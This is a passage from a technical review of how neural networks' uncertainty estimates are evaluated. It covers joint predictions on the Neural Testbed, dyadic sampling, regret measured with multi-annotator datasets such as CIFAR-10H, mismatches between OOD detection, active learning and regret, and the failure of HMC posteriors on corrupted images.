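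Prior functions don't require an ensemble of full networks. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues attach a small extra network, the "epinet", to an ordinary one. The epinet takes random numbers as an additional input and contains a fixed random part that serves as a prior function. On ImageNet, adding an epinet hardly changed a classifier's marginal predictions, but the combined model had a better joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks.

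### How far the Testbed's ranking can be trusted

The ensemble with prior functions had an advantage in the Testbed, because its prior functions were drawn from the same process that generated the data. The ordinary ensemble had no comparable information. The score measures distance from the generator's posterior, so it combines errors in a method's prior with errors in its inference. A better prior may therefore explain part of the gap between the two ensembles.

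The generator also has the same architecture as most of the networks the methods trained, which is rarely true of real data. The researchers tuned every method on the loss for one prediction plus a tenth of the loss for ten. This is a fair way to compare joint predictions, but some methods might have had better accuracy or calibration with other settings. The researchers suggest the tuning and the matching architecture as reasons why the methods' marginal scores differ less here than on other benchmarks.

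To check robustness, they kept the tuned settings and changed the generating network's activation function or its width, from 5 to 100 units per layer. The methods' joint losses remained highly correlated across these generators, but their marginal losses did not, and some pairs of generators produced opposite rankings by marginal loss. The joint ranking therefore doesn't depend on one particular generator, although all the generators tested were small random networks.

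Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, tested another method, the linearised Laplace approximation, on seven of the Testbed's two-dimensional problems. This method treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the trained values, which makes it a Gaussian process that gives joint predictions directly. Its loss was 0.57 or 0.64, depending on how they tuned it, on a scale where always predicting 0.5 scores 1. A single network scored 0.39 and a deep ensemble 0.38. All of them were about 92 per cent accurate.

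The result surprised Kristiadi and colleagues, who expected the method to do at least as well as a single network. They call the result preliminary and don't specify how many simultaneous predictions the loss covers. Their formula averages over the weights separately for each input, and multiplying such averages would discard the dependence between labels. However, other ways of computing the predictions gave comparable results.

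### Do better joint predictions lead to better choices?

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Wen and colleagues describe a version with K actions. All but the last give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability on each try. The last gives the same reward every time, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0. A system whose predictions capture this difference can try the last action first, and one try shows whether to keep choosing it. With only the marginal predictions, all the actions look the same, so finding the best policy takes a number of attempts proportional to K.

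A harder version of the Testbed's experiment had 1,000 actions, each a point in a 50-dimensional space, and a random network determined the reward probabilities. The methods chose actions by Thompson sampling, which *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes as picking each action with the probability that it is the best. To do this, the system draws one network from its approximate posterior, takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that network, and updates on the result.

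After 50,000 steps, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action was highly correlated with the Testbed loss on ten predictions scored jointly, but not significantly correlated with the loss on one. This supports the use of joint scores, but the comparison covered only six methods and excluded stochastic-gradient MCMC, which needed too much computation. The two methods with prior functions, the hypermodel and one of the ensembles, also had the best joint losses. The correlation across repeated runs may therefore largely reflect the difference between methods with and without prior functions.

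Theory doesn't fill this gap. Wen and colleagues prove that, for a variant of Thompson sampling with K actions that pay 0 or 1, the expected reward lost over T steps is at most

√(½ K T ln K) + (K/√(2n) + √(2ε)) T

Here the system predicts n rounds of outcomes for all K actions jointly, and ε bounds the KL divergence of that prediction from the exact one. With ten actions and n = 10, the term K/√(2n) is 2.2 per step, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1 per step. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 5,000 rounds. The theorem shows that sufficiently long joint predictions are enough for good decisions, but it doesn't show that a score on ten predictions is enough.

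Some methods of choosing actions don't use joint predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the linearised Laplace approximation in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the minimum of a function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times. The approximation matched or beat a tuned Gaussian process on all three test problems, despite its poor Testbed score. They chose each new point by expected improvement, which depends only on the marginal prediction at each candidate point. They attribute the success mainly to the accuracy of the underlying networks.

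### Test inputs that tell us nothing about each other

Joint scores have a practical problem when there are many possible inputs. Osband and colleagues explain it in their 2022 paper with a bag of M coins. Each coin has its own unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The tester picks ten coins at random, with replacement, and asks for a joint prediction of one flip of each. If no coin comes up twice, the flips are independent, so a method that treats all flips as independent makes exactly the right prediction.

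With 1,000 coins, the chance of picking any coin more than once in ten picks is about 4 per cent. The method that ignores all dependence therefore scores only about 0.0025 nats worse on average than the exact posterior predictive, even though it can never learn which coins are good. Similarly, random test inputs in a high-dimensional space are usually so far apart that knowing one label barely helps to predict another.

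Osband and colleagues propose dyadic sampling, which makes dependence between predictions affect the score more. The tester draws two inputs at random, then builds a batch of ten by repeatedly picking one of the two at random and generating a new label for each pick. In the coin example, the method that ignores dependence now loses about 0.77 nats, roughly 300 times as much as before.

Repeating just one input wouldn't be enough. A method could then get a perfect score by assuming that all the coins share a single unknown bias, even though that assumption would make the method useless for choosing between them. With two inputs, the tester can also penalise a method for treating independent coins as dependent.

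They confirmed this with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. With five or more input variables, the exact predictions did not get down to half the loss of a method that gives every label a probability of 0.5, even when 10,000 random test inputs were scored together. Dyadic batches of ten clearly separated the two. In a version of the Testbed with 100 input variables, random batches no longer showed differences between joint and marginal performance, but dyadic batches did, and they ranked the methods in much the same order as random batches had with two input variables. As the number of input variables grew, prior functions also helped with larger training sets.

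Dyadic sampling is a heuristic that tests pairs of inputs, so a method can pass it while getting the joint predictions for three or more inputs wrong. Suppose each of three coins always lands on its own fixed side, equally likely to be heads or tails, and the third lands heads exactly when the first two match. Any two of these coins are independent, so no test of pairs would catch a model that treats all three as independent. Osband and colleagues acknowledge this but expect pairs to suffice for most problems. For a Gaussian process, the means and the covariances between pairs determine the whole distribution.

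They also applied the test to ten real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. After tuning, the methods' marginal scores did not differ significantly, but their dyadic scores differed greatly. These dyadic scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those on the Testbed.

This replication is weaker than it looks, because the real datasets have only one label per input and the researchers treated that label as certain. Repeating an input repeats its label, whereas the Testbed generates a new one each time. Suppose people label an ambiguous image "yes" half the time, and a batch contains that image five times. A model that correctly treats each label as a separate coin toss has a log loss of 5 ln 2 = 3.47 nats, while one that wrongly treats the label as fixed but unknown has a loss of only 0.69. On such data, methods score better if they attribute all uncertainty to lack of knowledge, even when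 some of it is noise.

### Checking correlations separately

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, had already found that joint log-likelihood on random batches of real data adds little to marginal log-likelihood. They concluded that joint log-likelihood is a poor measure of how well a model captures dependence. Wen and colleagues object that a small joint KL divergence guarantees good decisions, which a small marginal one doesn't. Both points can be right because the finding concerns batches of mostly unrelated inputs, while the guarantee covers decisions that depend on the same outcomes as the joint prediction.

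Wang and colleagues' solution is to score the correlations by themselves. For regression, the predictive correlation between two inputs is

ρ(x, x′) = Cov(f(x), f(x′)) / (sd f(x) × sd f(x′))

under the model's posterior. On synthetic data from a Gaussian process, they could compute the exact correlations and compare each method's with them. On real data, they replaced every method's means and variances with those of a common reference model and kept only its correlations. They then computed the joint log-likelihood on batches of five inputs that the reference model considered strongly correlated. Each method served as the reference in turn, so that the choice would not favour any of them.

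The table gives the average rank over eight UCI regression datasets, where 0 is best and 6 is worst. The functional network is a Bayesian network trained in function space.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| HMC | 1.82 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.91 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 |
| Functional network | 2.28 |
| Variational inference with correlated weights | 3.88 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 4.36 |
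| Dropout sampling | 4.73 |

Dropout came last even though it did well on marginal log-likelihood. On the synthetic data, the ranking agreed with how closely each method's correlations matched the exact ones and with how well each method chose new training data.

Deep ensembles did nearly as well as HMC here, but hardly better than a single network on the Testbed. The task here was regression and the Testbed's was classification, and the two tests measured different quantities. An ensemble can get the correlations between function values right while badly underestimating how uncertain it should be, because shrinking every member's deviation from the ensemble's average to a tenth would leave those correlations unchanged. A joint loss penalises both kinds of error, so finding out which one a method makes requires measuring the correlations as well.

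### Can a network learn through its joint predictions?

Kirsch and colleagues consider marginal loss the right measure for a model that stays fixed after training and joint loss the right one for a model that keeps learning. But a fixed model may need good joint predictions too, as in the film example. A model that learns from a stream of data needs them even if its users care only about the next single prediction. Wen and colleagues prove that such a model can predict nearly as well as the exact posterior only if its stored parameters keep nearly all the information that past data provide about the joint distribution of future labels.

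Kirsch and colleagues criticise dyadic sampling for testing only whether a model can update on two inputs at a time. They propose a more demanding test, in which the tester gives the model new labelled examples and updates its predictions without retraining it. If the method produces sampled networks, the tester weights each one by the probability it gives to the new labels. The tester then compares the updated predictions with those of a model retrained on the same examples.

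They tried this on MNIST with dropout sampling, drawing 10,000 networks for each update and adding five labelled images at a time. The table shows the average change relative to the model before the update.

| New images | Method | Change in log loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | Reweighting | +0.16 | −5.7% |
| Chosen to be informative | Retraining | −0.062 | +2.0% |
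| Chosen at random | Reweighting | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Chosen at random | Retraining | −0.075 | +1.8% |

Reweighting made the predictions worse on the examples that should have been most informative. With exact inference, reweighting and retraining would give the same predictions. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that simple sampling can't cover such a high-dimensional weight space. They tested only dropout, which barely beat a single network on the Testbed and ranked last on predictive correlations. They suggest repeating the experiment with better approximations such as HMC.

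## Do detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing data to label measure epistemic uncertainty?

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing data to label mostly don't measure epistemic uncertainty when it is defined as how much a prediction would improve if the model knew the true probabilities. When researchers measured that improvement directly, the methods that did best at these tasks were often not the ones whose uncertainty estimates matched it. Researchers adopted the tasks because ordinary datasets have one label per input, which isn't enough to separate noise from lack of knowledge.

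### Three stand-ins

To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, researchers train a model on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and run it on a mixture of new CIFAR-10 images and images from other datasets. The model's uncertainty should be higher for the OOD images. These are called "near" OOD if they resemble the training data and "far" OOD if they don't, as with textures or house numbers.

The usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, with ties counting as one half. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.5, the OOD image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Assigning scores at random gives 0.5 on average. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a paper on a software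 library for uncertainty methods, explain that OOD detection is an appealing test because an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance.

Active learning starts with a small labelled dataset and a large pool of unlabelled inputs. In each round, the model scores each unlabelled input, people label the highest-scoring ones, and the tester retrains the model. Benchmarks report the average test accuracy over the rounds. Epistemic uncertainty seems the natural score because it is defined as the uncertainty that more data could remove.

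In selective prediction, the model abstains on the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores. The tester measures its error on the rest at every level of coverage, the share of inputs the model still answers. This task best suits total uncertainty, but Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that researchers commonly use it to evaluate estimates of epistemic uncertainty too.

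### Regret

Regret is how much a prediction's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction for the same input. Let p be the true distribution of labels for an input and q the model's predicted distribution. As an earlier section showed, the expected log loss is the entropy of p plus KL(p ‖ q). Even someone who knew p would incur the entropy, so the entropy is the aleatoric part of the loss and the KL divergence is the regret.

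The regret depends on the loss. Suppose an image shows a cat with probability 0.9 and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. It is zero if the loss depends only on the predicted class, because "cat" is the best guess under both probabilities.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, proposed a model that abstains when its expected regret exceeds a fixed threshold. The classical rule abstains when the total expected loss is too high. The two rules differ when predicting the toss of a coin known to be fair, where the expected loss is high but the expected regret is zero because no predictor could do better.

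A model's actual regret can't be calculated because p is unknown, but a posterior gives an expected value. If the parameter setting θ were the true one, the regret of the posterior predictive q would be KL(p_θ ‖ q). The average of this regret over the posterior equals the mutual information between the label and θ. For the first section's ensemble, with "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both are 0.37 nats. Under squared loss, the expected regret is the posterior variance of the predicted mean, which is 1.80 at x = 3 in the one-weight example.

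Mutual information is therefore a forecast of regret. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading epistemic estimates by how well they predict the actual regret. The grading requires many inputs, because even a sound forecast can differ from the actual regret on any single input. In the one-weight example, the actual regret at x = 3 is zero if the true slope is 0.8 and 1.44 if it is 0.4.

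### Each task has a different best score

Paplhám and colleagues compare the scores that would solve each task perfectly:

| Task | Best possible score for an input x |
|---|---|
| OOD detection | Density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among familiar inputs |
| Active learning (one label) | Expected fall in test error after retraining with a label for x |
| Selective prediction | Total expected loss at x (noise plus regret) |
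| Identifying regret | Regret at x |

The density ratio between OOD and in-distribution inputs detects at least as many OOD inputs as any other score with the same rate of false alarms, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This ratio doesn't involve the labels or the model's predictions.

The best score for active learning depends on the whole test distribution, while regret concerns a single input. Suppose one kind of image makes up 1 per cent of the test data and has a regret of 1 nat, another makes up 50 per cent and has a regret of 0.1 nats, and labelling one image of either kind would remove all the regret for that kind. Labelling the first kind lowers the average regret by 0.01 nats and labelling the second lowers it by 0.05, so the second is the better choice even though it has less regret per image.

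If the goal of active learning is to learn as much as possible about the parameters from one label, the best score for choosing an input is the mutual information between its label and the parameters, which is also the expected regret under log loss. But benchmarks measure the accuracy of the retrained model, and they usually add labels in batches, where the highest-scoring inputs may all provide the same information.

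Two images show how selective prediction differs from identifying regret. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the classifier gives each 0.5. The expected log loss is 0.69 nats, all of it due to noise. The second is certainly a cat, and the classifier gives "cat" 0.55. The expected log loss is 0.60 nats, all of it regret. A system that minimises total loss should abstain on the first image before the second, while one that minimises regret should abstain on the second before the first.

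Paplhám and colleagues also built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew every quantity exactly. The curve oscillated quickly in one region, a second region had few training points, and a third had a lot of noise. They used each score to pick a fifth of the inputs. The sets picked using total loss and regret had an overlap of 0.26 (the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either). The set picked using total loss had almost no overlap (at most 0.01) with those picked using the scores for OOD detection and active learning. The model could represent the true curve, so misspecification can't explain the differences.

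### Fourteen methods and fifty labels per image

Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on real images using datasets in which several people labelled each image. They treated each label's share of the votes as its true probability. CIFAR-10H, introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. DCIC is a suite of smaller datasets, including ones of plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces with people's guesses of the subject's age.

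They tested fourteen uncertainty methods on each task, using the same trained networks except in active learning, which requires retraining. For regret, they gradually removed the images with the highest epistemic estimates and measured the average regret on the remaining images. They normalised the result so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 means a random one. The table shows six of the methods on CIFAR-10H under log loss, with ranks among all fourteen in brackets.

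| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Active-learning accuracy | Selective prediction (lower is better) | Regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.861 (5) | 80.7% (3) | 0.058 (1) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 79.8% (4) | 0.288 (2) | 0.246 (2) |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.831 (9) | 62.3% (14) | 0.380 (3) | 0.375 (4) |
| Laplace approximation (last layer) | 0.872 (4) | 77.5% (8) | 0.506 (8) | 0.476 (7) |
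| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 83.1% (1) | 0.495 (7) | 0.478 (8) |
| Dropout sampling (rate 0.1) | 0.834 (8) | 78.6% (5) | 0.573 (10) | 0.540 (10) |

Of the fourteen methods, the deep ensemble ranks first at near-OOD detection and active learning but eighth on regret. SWAG ranks second on regret but eleventh at near-OOD detection.

The regret ranking reflects how well a method orders its own errors, whatever their size. Evidential deep learning comes first, but without the normalisation it comes last, with an average regret of 0.81 nats compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble. A user who wants accurate predictions on the remaining images should therefore look at the rankings with and without normalisation. The ranking also depends on the loss. Evidential deep learning falls to thirteenth under the Brier score, and the regret rankings under log loss and the Brier score have a correlation of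 only 0.42.

The next table gives the correlation between the regret ranking and each of the other rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Dataset | OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 near, 0.47 far | −0.08 | 0.92 |

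On CIFAR-10H, regret rankings from different random seeds have a correlation of 0.93, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the low correlations there. The DCIC medians exclude three of the eight datasets because the regret rankings on those three were not stable across seeds.

Fourteen methods are a small sample. A 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.18 would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.65, so regret and near-OOD detection could still be moderately related. Removing NatPN, a network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities and came last on both tasks, would lower the correlation to about −0.03. The agreement on APPA-REAL also shows that OOD detection is sometimes related to regret.

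Active-learning performance may agree so little with regret because it depends mainly on how well the model predicts. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing data to label for the same network. Average accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with low regret in the retrained networks, but only 0.17 with how well the epistemic estimate ranked that regret. Hofman, Damke and colleagues similarly found that, on CIFAR-10, ensembles trained on randomly chosen data did as well as a single network trained on data it had chosen carefully.

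### When selective prediction separates from regret

The close agreement between selective prediction and regret depends on the networks' training. The CIFAR-10H networks learned from one label per image, and 69 per cent of their log loss was regret. Ranking images by total loss therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by regret, with a correlation of 0.99, so a method that does well on one task does well on the other.

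On DCIC, Paplhám and colleagues also trained networks on the vote shares, which brought the predictions closer to the votes and reduced regret. Regret's median share of the loss fell from 59 to 37 per cent, and the median correlation between loss and regret fell from 0.95 to 0.76. The change was especially large on Treeversity#6, a dataset of tree images, where regret's share of the loss fell from 59 to 23 per cent. The correlation between the rankings of methods by selective prediction and by regret was 0.25 on that dataset, compared with 0.98 for networks trained on one label per image. The regret ranking was still stable, with a correlation of 0.82 between seeds.

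### Choosing labels by the true regret

If epistemic uncertainty means regret, a perfect estimate of it would equal the true regret at every input. DCIC and APPA-REAL have votes for the images in the pool, so Paplhám and colleagues could test how well such an estimate would work for choosing which images to label.

Choosing images to label by their true regret did poorly on DCIC. For networks trained on vote shares, it changed average accuracy by between −2.8 and +1.4 per cent relative to choosing at random. For networks trained on one label per image, it was worse than random on six of seven datasets, by 1 to 7 per cent. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its predictions, beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. One possible reason is that the rounds usually added 500 images at a time, and the network may make the same mistake on many of the images with the most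 regret, which would make some of their labels redundant.

True regret worked better on APPA-REAL. When models were trained on vote shares, it beat random choice for all fourteen methods, though for ten of them the method's own epistemic or total estimate did even better. True regret can therefore be a useful guide to which data to label, but a low score in active learning is still weak evidence that a method's epistemic estimates are wrong.

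### What vote shares can and can't show

Even fifty votes only approximate the true probabilities. If a model gave exactly the right probabilities for a two-class question, its measured regret would still average about 1/(2 × 50) = 0.01 nats. This is small compared with the 0.34 nats of an ordinary network on CIFAR-10H, but the error grows with fewer votes.

Collecting more votes would not establish how vote shares relate to the true label probabilities. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, argue that disagreement between annotators can leave several label distributions plausible. They treat the most popular label's share of the votes as its minimum probability and allow the remaining probability to go to any label. If 70 per cent of people label an image "cat", the true probability of "cat" could then be anything from 0.7 to 1, and a model that gives "cat"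 a probability of 0.85 could have a regret between zero and 0.16 nats.

Regret compares a prediction with the best one that any model could make, so it also includes errors that don't come from a lack of data, as Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge. For example, when the model in an earlier section assumes too little noise, exact inference brings the mutual information to zero as data accumulate, but a regret of 0.085 nats remains. A regret test would count this against the method even though the inference is exact, so the test can't replace a comparison with the exact posterior.

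Much of the regret on CIFAR-10H seems to come from limited data. In the active-learning experiment with images randomly selected for labelling, average regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

### Is the model uncertain, or is the input unfamiliar?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using a classifier's uncertainty for OOD detection. That uncertainty is about which of the known labels applies, whereas OOD detection is about whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs need not be uncertain about an aeroplane that happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs.

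Using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images leads to two kinds of error. It can flag familiar images that are merely ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. When Li and colleagues compared these with images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar images, which then go undetected. Uncertainty barely distinguished pictures of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet images. At a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, common uncertainty scores also accepted more than 60 per cent of out-of-distribution images on average.

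Using only the epistemic part does not solve the problem, because it shrinks as training data accumulate, even if the new data all resemble the old. In the one-weight example, increasing the number of observations at x = 1 from one to 100 reduces the epistemic variance at x = 3 from 1.80 to 0.02, although the model still has no training data near x = 3. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks with a Laplace approximation for its last layer. It became worse at detecting other classes as the amount of training data increased.

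Modelling the density of familiar inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because the best score also depends on the OOD distribution. In one of their examples, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The ratio of OOD density to familiar density rises with x, so the best detector flags large values and has an AUROC of 0.92. A detector that uses only the familiar density, even the exact one, flags any value far from 0, so it raises false alarms at values such as −3 and has an AUROC of 0.86.

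The objection is convincing about what uncertainty can guarantee, but uncertainty can still be useful for detection. The deep ensemble's AUROC of 0.90 on near-OOD images would be good enough for some purposes. Whether it is good enough for a given system depends on which unfamiliar inputs the system receives, and a benchmark can include only some of these.

### Matching the measure to the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier conclude from such mismatches that users should choose and test an uncertainty measure for the decision it will support. For selective prediction, they prove that it is best to abstain in order of expected loss, so a user should rank inputs by total uncertainty under the application's loss. For OOD detection, they compared measures of epistemic uncertainty based on different losses, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, and mutual information worked best. With a deep ensemble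 and images of house numbers as the OOD data, it had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.776 for a version that measures only disagreement about the most probable class. Citing Li and colleagues, they caution that this result may not hold for other kinds of unfamiliar input.

For active learning, the order was reversed, and the version based on the most probable class needed the fewest labels. This is probably because a new label helps most when plausible models predict different classes, rather than the same class with different confidence. This version's advantage may not be general, since in Paplhám and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, switching a deep ensemble to it from mutual information raised average accuracy only from 83.1 to 83.4 per cent.

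The best method also changes with the task in the probly library's benchmark, which tests many more methods. On ImageNet, a single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at far-OOD detection. Evidential deep learning was among the worst on both tasks, although it came first on two of the four tasks in the CIFAR-10H table. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because probly's selective-prediction measure rewards accuracy as well as good ordering.

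The benchmark also casts doubt on the usual reason for using epistemic uncertainty in active learning. Choosing data to label by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing it by epistemic uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, no method beat training an ordinary network on the examples where its two most probable classes were closest in probability, and most did no better than training one on randomly chosen examples. These findings are compatible with the 2025 result, which mainly compared versions of epistemic uncertainty with each other.

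Task-specific testing is good advice for anyone who has a particular decision in mind. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should be judged on how well it detects them, whatever its regret. But success at detection isn't evidence about regret, which matters to a user deciding whether to collect more data or consult an expert about a particular case.

### Should the two parts of uncertainty be uncorrelated?

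Researchers have also judged epistemic estimates by how much they differ from aleatoric ones. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) split the uncertainty of twelve methods on ImageNet into the members' average entropy (aleatoric) and the mutual information (epistemic) in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. The two parts ranked the images in nearly the same order, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the estimates hardly capture two different kinds of uncertainty.

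They accepted that some correlation is inevitable, since ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images to learn from than clear ones. To estimate how much, they correlated the disagreement between human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates and found values of at most 0.45.

Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can also be strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the entropy of the votes and the regret had a correlation of 0.87. The 0.45 may be too low because it relies on the models' epistemic estimates, and errors in these would weaken the correlation. But the 0.87 comes from networks trained on one label per image. Such networks tend to be confident even when people disagree, so their regret is high on the ambiguous images. For networks trained on vote shares, the correlations on the DCIC datasets ranged from −0.16 to 0.62.

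The reply shows that a high correlation alone doesn't prove that a method has failed to separate the two parts. A low correlation doesn't prove success either. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with a detector that measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training data. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.15, but the researchers judged the detector's epistemic quality by OOD detection, so the result doesn't show that the detector identifies regret.

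A more direct test is whether using both estimates works better than using one. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, for a user who wants to limit both total loss and regret, the best score is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts, with at least half the weight on the epistemic part. Separate estimates could therefore help on the Treeversity#6 and Pig datasets, where total loss and regret order the images quite differently. But the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was typically only 9 per cent closer to the optimum than its best single estimate on Treeversity#6, and 4 per cent closer on Pig. On most of the other datasets, separate estimates can add little, because total loss and regret order the images so similarly that one score is nearly optimal for every such user.

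## Is the exact posterior the right standard?

The exact posterior is the right standard for judging inference, but a method can match it closely and still predict badly. On corrupted images, the most careful approximation of a neural network's posterior gave less accurate predictions than several cruder ones. Researchers have also often improved test scores by making the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule implies. Some of these results come from poor priors or likelihoods and others from approximation errors, and comparison with an exact posterior helps to tell which.

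### The case for it

A prior, a likelihood and training data together imply exactly one posterior predictive. Any other result from an algorithm is an error, which a tester can look for and fix without first knowing whether the assumptions are true.

Leaving such an error in place also makes the model harder to improve. In an earlier example, a model assumed a noise variance of 1 when the real one was 1.7, and a faulty algorithm scored well because it made the posterior variance seven times too large. Suppose that someone now corrects the noise variance, while the algorithm keeps making the same sevenfold error. The expected log-likelihoods are:

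| Inference | Noise variance 1 (wrong) | Noise variance 1.7 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −1.739 | −1.686 |
| Faulty | −1.684 | −1.744 |

The correction improves the exact posterior's score but worsens the faulty algorithm's score, so a researcher who had only the faulty algorithm would conclude that the correction was a mistake.

### Corrupted images

The strongest evidence against using the exact posterior as the standard comes from the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues that supplied the reference posterior for CIFAR-10. They also tested their methods on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. The table gives averages over all corruptions and intensities. In the HMC row, total variation compares one chain with the other two.

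| Method | Accuracy | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 78.2% | 0.203 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical with preconditioner | 73.4% | 0.205 |
| Single network | 71.0% | 0.334 |
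| HMC | 70.9% | 0.133 |

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images and the least accurate here, though the gap between it and a single network is well within the variation between runs. At high intensities, the single network was clearly better. Among the samplers that need less compute, the one closest to HMC was also less accurate than plain Langevin dynamics.

The HMC chains differ more from each other on these images than on clean ones, so poor convergence could explain part of the result. But another mechanism would make even the exact posterior fail.

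### Weights that the training data leave free

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. In MNIST, for example, the pixels near the border are black in every image, which means their value is zero, and multiplying them by any weight still gives zero. The data therefore provide no information about those weights, and if the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior.

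Ordinary training instead searches for the single most probable setting of the weights, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, a weight that doesn't help fit the data goes to zero, so the border pixels don't affect the MAP network's predictions.

The difference matters once noise makes those pixels non-zero. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(wx), where x is a border pixel and w still has its prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If x is 3 in a corrupted image, the unit's output is 0 in the MAP network but averages 3/√(2π) ≈ 1.2 over the posterior. In a linear model, the average of wx would stay at zero and only the uncertainty would grow, but in a network with ReLU units the prediction also shifts.

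The same thing happens with any linear dependence among the inputs. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the training images, only the sum of their weights affects the fit. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, and it affects the predictions when a corruption makes the pixels unequal. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, the dependence has to hold within the patches the filter covers.

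To test the explanation, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to MNIST images in chosen directions. Noise in the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the HMC network badly but hardly affected the MAP network. In the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. The damage can be large in practice, as on the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, where HMC was 44 per cent accurate and the MAP network 69 per cent.

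Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average several MAP solutions. Dropout sampling and SWAG also stay close to MAP solutions. All three methods are robust here partly because they do not reproduce the exact posterior's uncertainty about the unused weights.

This doesn't mean that Bayes' rule gave the wrong answer. Under the prior, a border pixel was as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit, which few people would believe. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues replaced this prior, in the first layer only, with a Gaussian whose covariance is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale, and ε is a small constant. Under the new prior, weights vary little in directions in which the inputs don't vary. With the same HMC inference, this change made the networks much more robust, often about as robust as deep ensembles. However, HMC still did worse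 than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed a further change to its prior.

### Cold posteriors

Another challenge comes from changing the posterior's temperature, T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has T below 1 and concentrates more probability near the peaks, while a "warm" one is more spread out. As T approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain. In the one-weight example from the first section, cooling to T = 0.1 leaves the slope's posterior mean at 0.8 but cuts its variance from 0.2 to 0.02.

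Some authors apply the power only to the likelihood, so papers on temperature are not always about the same distribution. With this version, at T = 0.1, the observation would count ten times and the prior once, so the mean would move to 40/41, about 0.98.

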